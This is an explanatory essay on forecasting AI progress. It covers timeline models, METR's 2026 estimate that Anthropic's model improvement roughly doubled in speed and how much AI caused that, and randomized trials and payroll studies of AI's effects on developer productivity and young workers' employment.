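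By the middle of the year the AI Futures Project had conceded that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses" and added two alternatives. One extrapolates the leading developer's revenue, and the other extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The second method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that uplift would be 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. It would take 44 months starting from an uplift of 1.04, the lowest current value Kokotajlo considered.

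All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo called some reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the same people chose the settings for all three, Lifland had seen results from a simplified uplift model before choosing his, and each method feeds into the same equations for how fast effective compute grows. The update also corrected another causal error, in which the model had treated today's pace as what people would achieve without AI and then added AI's help on top. This error had made the forecast too early.

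### METR's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa of METR wanted to know how much of this machinery was necessary. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) drops the time horizon, the steeper curve and the separate treatment of research judgement. Two equations remain:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · (log(C · S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of algorithms, L the number of human researchers, C compute, and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of all tasks doubles the human effort on each of the rest. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and compute contribute, and β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do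 half the tasks, and v sets how steeply f rises.

The model's median date for automating 99 percent of AI research and development is in 2032. Kwa describes the settings as educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. The date is most sensitive to two of them, v and β. The guessed range for v implies that going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes anywhere from 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

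A simplified calculation shows the effect of that range. Suppose AI could do 37.5 percent of the tasks in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range. Suppose also that effective compute keeps growing at Kwa's starting rate of 13-fold a year, which is 2.6-fold growth in compute multiplied by fivefold improvement in algorithms.

| Effective compute needed to go from 50 to 73 percent | Date of 99 percent automation |
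|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | Around the start of 2029 |
| 17-fold | Autumn 2031 |
| 67-fold | Spring 2034 |

With the middle value of v, starting from 25 percent instead of 50 delays the date by only about 15 months. Estimating v would require measuring the share of automated work repeatedly as AI systems improve, but there was very little automation to measure before 2025. For the same reason, Kwa doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years.

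The parameter β can't be estimated from today's growth rate alone. That rate, the yearly change in S divided by S, contains the factor S^(−β), which equals 1 for any β if S is set to 1 today. Past growth provides some evidence about β, but researchers, compute and algorithms all grew together, so a forecaster has to assume how much labour and compute each contributed before estimating β.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His own model predicts a date before 2036 unless v is low and β is also high. But both his model and the AI Futures Model assume that automation increases smoothly with effective compute. If automating the last tasks requires something other than more effective compute, such as kinds of experience that developers can't easily supply, both models would be wrong,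 and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

### What the causal terms added

No one has yet shown that these models forecast better than a simple trend extrapolation. The crudest extrapolation available in December 2025 extended AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, until it reached $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. That gave a date at the end of 2031, the same month as the 33-parameter model's forecast for a superhuman coder. The forecasters revised their dates a few months later, mainly because of a steeper time-horizon trend and a lower threshold on it. Forecasters have used new data mostly to update the trends in these models, and have changed the causal parts when someone found a mistake.

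One benefit of explicit models is that people can find their mistakes. Readers could pick out Cotra's algorithmic growth rate, replace it and run the model again. The assumption that ideas never get harder to find was noticed only because it was in an equation, and correcting it changed a forecast that many people were relying on. Someone who had only announced a date of 2027 could have held the same belief without anybody noticing. But the forecasters themselves found that error, months after publication, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test such models and compare them with outcomes.

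Stating causal assumptions also lets forecasters answer questions that extending a trend line can't. The AI Futures Project, for example, now simulates the leading developer's training runs partly to estimate the effect of a limit on compute. That estimate depends heavily on how automation responds to compute and how quickly new ideas become harder to find, the two quantities that past data constrain least. So far, stating the assumptions has made these forecasts easier to correct, but there is no evidence that it has made them more accurate.

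## Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 and how much of it AI caused

The timeline models all include a term for AI's help with AI research, but for years there was too little automation to estimate it from. By late 2026 researchers could examine Anthropic, which uses its own Claude models throughout its research. In November METR judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. People have disputed both how much progress sped up and why, and better curve fitting can help only with the first question.

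### The bend of 2024

Forecasters had found an acceleration before Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures for acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and another built from WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It judged the curves by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues had done with the cost laws. This meant fitting each curve to the early data, measuring its error over the next six months, then adding one more observation and repeating the process.

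On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines instead of one, with one line for ordinary language models and the other for reasoning models (those trained to reason at length). Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. Several smoothly accelerating curves also forecast well, so the data don't establish a precise growth rate. Developers that release models more often can appear to progress faster, but the result held when Epoch AI filled in values for the days between releases.

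This is good evidence that the trend's slope changed, but weaker evidence about the cause, because the label "reasoning models" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning, their models wrote out longer chains of reasoning, and users applied more compute to each answer. These changes are collinear, so the split between the two lines can't show how much each one contributed.

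WeirdML was the one measure that showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused reinforcement learning on. This is what we would expect if reinforcement learning on similar tasks drove the acceleration on the other measures. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a real acceleration.

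### Mythos Preview: a jump or a steeper line

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it had trained in a much bigger run than its earlier models. The company has its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. A straight line fitted to the AECI scores of eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate.

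A bigger training run could have produced a one-off jump, after which progress would continue at the old pace from a higher level. Progress could also have sped up some months earlier. We can't tell from a single model which happened. If Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, a model released six months later would be about 6 points above the old trend line even without a jump.

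Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic released soon after Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the old line. This favoured a jump over a general speed-up, which should have lifted both models. But it didn't rule out a speed-up caused by Mythos itself, because Anthropic had little time to use Mythos in building Opus 4.7.

Later models made it hard to argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. After a one-off jump, they should have stayed a constant distance above the old trend line, but the gap kept growing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with an unchanged pace otherwise, but argues that the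 internal models rule this out.

A combination of a jump and a steeper slope is still possible. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the points quite well. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord similarly allowed for the jump and got a slope only 1.4 times the earlier one.

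Whether the faster progress includes a one-off jump makes little difference to estimates of past progress, but it matters more for forecasts. The old rate was 13.6 points a year. Progress at 1.9 times that rate, with no jump, adds about 26 points in a year. Progress at 1.4 times that rate, plus a one-off jump of 7 points, also adds about 26. Over the following year, the first adds another 26 points and the second adds 19.

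### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the staff asked whether the growth of Anthropic's internal capabilities had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

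Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for internal models, training compute in several areas of work, records of efficiency gains, staff numbers, code output and its own surveys. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Lorica (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said they would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR had reason to doubt that it would find a marked acceleration. Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and progress depends heavily on compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast.

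The main published evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up is the AECI. Since October 2025 it has grown at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

| Analysis | Growth rate relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
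| Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| Ord, with a jump at Mythos | 1.4 |

The confidence interval describes the noise under one method. Changing the method moves the estimate over a wider range, down to 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. Rodriguez reports that almost every version still gave around two, so the 1.1 looks like an outlier.

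The 1.4 figure for all developers is harder to dismiss. Bot Mutiny describes two interpretations that METR offered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up. Or rival companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's gains look too small by comparison. The economist Karthik Tadepalli looked for an answer in public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but Rodriguez reports that the data convinced him of it.

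This evidence covers only tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have sped up less, and Anthropic's best models now get nearly everything right on many of the tests behind the index. The evidence could also understate the speedup. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores in mathematics haven't risen much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

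### Why METR gave most of the credit to AI

METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute had been growing before October 2025 too, so the earlier trend already included the effect of that growth. To cause the acceleration, compute would have had to start growing faster. METR could check this against the company's internal compute records, which outsiders can't see. Its finding is compatible with a jump at Mythos, because a developer can raise training compute in large steps while its average growth over several years stays the same.

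If training compute contributed no more than before, progress from everything else must have become more than 1.9 times as fast. In Ho and colleagues' estimates for the ECI, compute accounted for between a third and 55 percent of the rise in capability. If the same shares hold for Anthropic, its progress from better methods and data became 2.3 to 3 times as fast.

METR guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80 percent of it. It based this partly on ruling out other explanations. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none of them explained why it had lasted. Researchers in several areas also told METR that AI had sped up their work a lot. One said the company had found promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see what worked. The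 researchers mostly used Claude as an assistant, though some reported early signs that it could contribute on its own.

The AECI's trend steepened in October, around the time Claude became good enough to write code for hours without help. This coincidence is weak evidence that AI caused the faster progress, because METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If they had, a single steeper line could describe the whole following year only if those causes faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That could happen if a new training method gave a burst of quick gains. The data are also noisy enough to hide a slope that was still rising.

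At 1.9 times the old rate, the extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that extra speed, Anthropic would still have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

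METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR had seen this problem in its own trial, in which programmers misjudged how AI tools affected their speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises that trial. The staff estimates are still consistent with a doubling of progress, but also with many other figures.

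### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence that its staff had found most informative. METR kept the right to tell readers about this removal. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

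Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the research, though it was hard to say by how much.

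The redactions leave outsiders with almost nothing to test the 80 percent figure against, although they can still see the AECI points, draw other lines through them and argue about whether the slope is 1.4 or 1.9. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answered Ord's argument about the jump by pointing out that the AECI was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. The reply is fair, but readers still have to trust METR on evidence that METR itself describes as open to several plausible interpretations.

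METR disclosed two facts that bear on that trust. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Neither fact suggests an obvious bias towards finding a large acceleration.

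### Reasoning training that arrived late

Anthropic's faster progress may have had a cause other than AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the ECI by developer and finds that the acceleration of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress didn't accelerate until late 2025, when its rate also roughly doubled, and this is visible in ordinary ECI scores for public models. Since each company's trend accelerated once, the blogger asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, taking effect a year later.

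A trend among record-holders can hide this kind of pattern because it follows whichever company is ahead. Combined revenue has a similar problem. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Growth in the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it, which could happen without either company growing faster.

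Late adoption would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. It would also be the non-AI cause that METR suspected in late 2025. It explains the testimony of Anthropic's researchers less well, unless AI made them feel faster without much effect on the models. The two accounts differ most in their predictions. If Anthropic only adopted a better training method, its AECI should follow a straight line at the new slope and eventually flatten as the method's gains run out. If AI is speeding up the work that produces better AI, the slope should keep rising. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, but a year of scores from one company is too little to show which account is right.

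### How extra research compute would change AI's share

Extra research compute could also account for part of the speed-up. A formula like the one in METR's eight-parameter model shows how much difference it would make. With illustrative exponents that give labour slightly more weight than compute, it is

rate of progress = constant · L^0.55 · R^0.45

L is research labour, including whatever AI adds, and R is research compute. If research compute grew fast enough, it would account for so much of the gain that AI's share would fall below half.

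METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. As Denain and Wu of Epoch AI describe, companies also use compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release, so research compute can grow faster than the compute used for final training runs.

Research gets harder, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips, so labour and compute had to grow just to maintain the old pace of progress. Only growth beyond that counts as extra input. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and compute is held at its actual level, AI's share of the speedup is below half when research compute is more than about 2.3 times what the old pace required.

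Suppose Anthropic had 2.5 times as much compute as before, and AI made its research labour 1.5 times as effective. The extra compute would multiply the rate of progress by 2.5^0.45, or 1.51, and the more effective labour would multiply it by 1.5^0.55, or 1.25. Together they would multiply it by 1.89, which is close to METR's estimate. With the extra compute but without AI, progress would have been 1.51 times the old rate, so AI would account for 43 percent of the increase.

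The formula also implies that AI would have to make research labour about 3.5 times as effective to double the rate of progress without extra compute. If the 12-fold figure from the staff polls applied to all research labour, progress would be almost four times as fast, exceeding even the threefold speedup that METR would not have found surprising.

Anthropic does not publish its research compute, so the 2.5 and 1.5 are only illustrations. AI's share also depends on the exponents. In one check on their time-horizon forecast, Whitfill and colleagues gave labour about twice the weight of compute. With those weights and the same 2.5-fold compute, AI's share rises from 43 to 60 percent. Estimating the exponents from past growth is hard because researchers and research compute grew together.

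### If AI made the compute worth buying

The figure of 43 percent comes from a calculation that removes the AI but keeps the same number of chips. Without AI, Anthropic might have used fewer chips for research. A researcher who can give Claude ten ideas at once wants to run more experiments than one who must write the code for each, so some of the extra compute may be an effect of AI.

The formula can be used to estimate the size of this effect. The gain in progress from one more unit of compute is proportional to 0.45 · (L/R)^0.55, which depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. Suppose a company buys research compute until another unit is no longer worth its price. If AI makes its labour 1.5 times as effective, the company will buy 1.5 times as much compute, which restores the original ratio. In the example, AI then accounts for a factor of 1.5 in the 2.5-fold rise in compute, and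 other causes account for the remaining factor of 1.67.

| What happens to research compute if AI's help is removed | Progress without AI, relative to the old rate | AI's share of the extra speed |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 2.5 times the old requirement | 1.51 | 43% |
| It falls in proportion to labour, to 1.67 times | 1.26 | 71% |
| All of the extra compute disappears | 1.00 | 100% |

Every row uses the same formula and exponents, and the same actual rate of progress, 1.89. People can agree on every measured quantity and still disagree about whether AI caused less than half of the acceleration or most of it. METR's 80 percent would require compute to fall somewhat further than in the middle row.

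If a counterfactual means changing one driver and letting the others respond, the middle row shows what AI caused better than the top row does. But compute responds slowly. A company can move chips it already has from serving customers to research within weeks, but it orders data centres one or two years ahead. Anthropic may have ordered much of the compute it used in 2026 before AI was much help to its researchers. The top row is closer to the truth about what would happen next month if the researchers lost their AI.

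The bottom row is reasonable only for a very broad question, one that counts AI's role as a product as well as a research assistant. Anthropic pays for chips partly with revenue from Claude, so without capable AI it would have had far less money to spend. But METR asked only about AI's contribution to research.

Discussions of AI's "uplift" often leave the counterfactual unstated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one where its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour. This specifies what replaces AI's labour, but a complete counterfactual for the rate of progress would also have to specify the budget for chips.

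The choice affects what the acceleration implies about a runaway feedback loop. Tom Davidson divides the loop into three links: from capability to research labour, from labour to total research effort, and from effort back to capability. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling of speed from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that scarce compute will hold research back, though he allows that compute could become a bottleneck later. He adds that anyone who accepts the speed-up must now think at least one link is stronger than they had believed. Both inferences are weaker if research compute rose 2.5-fold, because compute would not have been scarce during that period and part of the speed-up would have come from outside the loop.

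### What depends on the cause

If a government or Anthropic itself wanted to slow the company's progress, it couldn't tell from the 1.9-fold speed-up alone whether restricting AI's role in research would be more effective than restricting chips. In the worked example, removing AI's help while leaving the chips alone would reduce the rate of progress by about 20 percent. If AI had instead caused the whole speed-up by making labour 3.2 times as effective, with no extra compute, removing its help would reduce the rate by 47 percent. Halving research compute would reduce it by 27 percent in both cases.

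The cause also matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Rodriguez describes this as the point where the company's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes such a speed-up or expects one. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring what happens inside its AI development.

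In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall speed-up of more than two plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

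METR's criticism of the rounding is right. A public statement that a speed-up is below a threshold should mention that the estimate is within 2 percent of it. But the threshold can be read in two ways that give different answers. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports the August claim as a comparison with how fast the research would move without AI, whereas the 1.9 is relative to how fast it moved in the past.

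METR guesses that progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. The overall rate is 1.9 times the old one, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.2). Anthropic could therefore be making nearly two years of progress in one year before AI has doubled the speed of its research. If AI still accounted for 80 percent of the extra speed, total progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate before AI doubled the pace. Whether Anthropic was close to its threshold in August depends on whether it compares its progress with the old rate or with the rate it would have without AI.

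On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company based this on what it expected from its next models and on how fast it was already progressing. Neither is an estimate of how much of the speed-up its existing models had caused. It was still evaluating the implications and had not said what it would do.

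## Forecasting AI's effects on work

Most forecasts of AI's effects are about more typical workers than Anthropic's researchers. Many assume that work will change about as fast as the models improve. METR could check this assumption in early 2025 because it measured both what AI models could do and how much they helped people. Its time-horizon trend was rising steeply, and someone who knew only that trend would have expected the models to save programmers time.

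### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The tasks came from mature software projects that the developers had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because the two groups of tasks differed only by chance and by access to AI, comparing their completion times gives a direct estimate of AI's effect.

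Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten a 100-minute task to 76 minutes. After the study, they believed the task had taken 80 minutes with AI, but it had actually taken 119.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, including the projects' quality standards and the developers' experience with AI tools. The developers' familiarity with the code is a likely reason the time-horizon trend was a poor guide. For its time horizons, METR compares AI with skilled newcomers, who are far slower than a project's own maintainers, so a model can outperform a newcomer and still slow a maintainer down.

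### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

The 2025 result applies to models that are now long out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Period | Time with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
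| 16 original developers | February to June 2025 | 119 minutes | 102 to 139 |
| 10 of the original developers | From August 2025 | 82 minutes | 62 to 109 |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 96 minutes | 85 to 109 |

The intervals around 119 and 82 overlap slightly, and six of the original developers are missing from the second figure, so the drop is less certain than it looks. METR thought the real speed-up was probably larger than the table shows, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them unaided. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take 20.

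Suppose a developer has tasks that would take 100 hours without AI. AI reduces the time needed by 5 percent on tasks that would take 60 of those hours and by half on the rest, so the total falls to 77 hours, a saving of 23 percent. If the developer submits only the first group to a randomized trial, the measured saving would be 5 percent. Random assignment doesn't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

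The study had other problems. One participant completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. METR called the results very weak evidence about how much the speed-up had grown, and began to redesign the study.

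One remedy is to give everyone the same task. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Participants couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best, and nobody had to work without AI. But the pilot compares two models on a single task, so it can't replace a comparison with working without AI.

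### Speed, value and finished software

Surveys are cheaper than trials, but they rely on the kind of judgement that proved wrong in the first trial. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

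How much AI speeds up work and how much value it adds are questions with different counterfactuals. Estimating the speedup means comparing the time the same tasks take with and without AI, but estimating the added value also means allowing for the different tasks people would have chosen without it. For example, a researcher may use AI to build in an hour a dashboard that would otherwise have taken a day. That is a large gain in speed, but the researcher might never have built the dashboard without AI, and it may add little value to the project.

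Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. The AI Futures Project's uplift method assumes that the multiplier minus one grows exponentially. In the survey, that quantity rose from 0.3 to 1 in a year, doubling about every seven months. But Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed down the developers in their early 2025 trial. Those developers' speed multiplier minus one was about −0.16, and exponential growth cannot turn a negative number into a positive one. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed. They do show how much an uplift trend can depend on whether its first point comes from a survey or a trial.

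Individual speed can also increase much more than output. Researchers at MIT and the Wharton School studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, agents that write code alongside the developer increased lines written by 741 percent and proposed code changes by 65 percent, but software releases by only 20 percent. The researchers attributed the smaller increase in releases to human bottlenecks in later stages of development, such as testing and review.

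If writing code became 8.4 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 20 percent rise in releases would mean that coding had originally taken about 19 percent of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 23 percent. Lines of code are a poor measure of speed, since AI may write more of them for the same purpose, but the 23 percent limit hardly depends on the exact speedup.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

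The effect on employment is harder to measure because nobody can randomly assign AI to half the economy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compare occupations instead in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. The paper's August 2026 version uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

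There was no sign of widespread job losses in the sample. Total employment rose about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). There was no comparable gap among older workers.

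The 19 percent figure describes the data. It equals AI's effect only under the causal assumption that employment in the two sets of occupations would have grown equally fast without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated a causal effect.

Some details point towards AI as a cause. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use it mainly to help with their own work. The decline is also steepest in the states that use Claude most. But those states may differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show which employers adopted AI.

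Firms adjusted by hiring fewer young people, with no sign that they dismissed more of them. This makes the trend in the gap hard to extrapolate, because a single cut in hiring could explain why the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Suppose everyone enters these jobs at 22 and leaves the age group at 26, and that firms cut hiring by 21 percent in late 2022 and kept it at the lower level. Each year another quarter of the group would come from the smaller intake. The gap would be about 14 percent by July 2025 and 19 percent by June 2026, and it would stop growing at 21 percent a few months later.

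In reality, many young workers leave such jobs sooner, so a single cut in hiring would have had its full effect earlier. The gap's continued widening would then mean that hiring had fallen further. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) updates the employment comparison monthly, so the next year of data should help show which account is more accurate.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

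Factors other than AI could have reduced hiring in the occupations it affects. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A tax change in 2022 stopped firms from deducting the cost of software development immediately, which made programmers more expensive to employ.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the last two explanations by removing computer occupations and, separately, technology firms. The results barely changed. To test other explanations, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for characteristics of each occupation.

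| Adjustment | Fall in employment at ages 22 to 25, relative to the least exposed fifth | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8.0 points | −3 to 19 |

Interest rates seem to explain little of the gap. Construction and other occupations sensitive to them tend to have low exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. The same researchers had made this case in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). The check isn't conclusive, because their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of high rates on office work.

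The role of remote work is more disputed. The economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for it greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could and still found the link in payroll data. They suspect the difference comes from the data, because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

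Adjusting for education halves the estimate, and researchers can reasonably disagree about whether to adjust. Language models are good at the written, formal knowledge that people learn at university, so a high share of graduates may simply be a sign of work that AI can do. In that case, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. But the adjustment is needed if graduates were struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so exposure and education are nearly collinear and the data can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

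The gap also changed before ChatGPT. By mid-2020, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed. By November 2022, it had fallen back to near its 2018 and 2019 level. The relative decline then continued for about another 17 points, whereas a simple correction of pandemic over-hiring should have ended at the earlier level. This is good evidence that over-hiring isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out a slower change that began earlier. Research by Morgan Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT.

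### Studies that find little effect

Several other studies have found small effects or none. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. It found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). A June 2026 review by the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited.

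These findings are compatible with a large fall in employment among young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. A shortfall of 21 points among those workers is at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs, which could easily go undetected in a study of total employment. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and people who already have jobs would notice a cut in hiring later than people looking for work.

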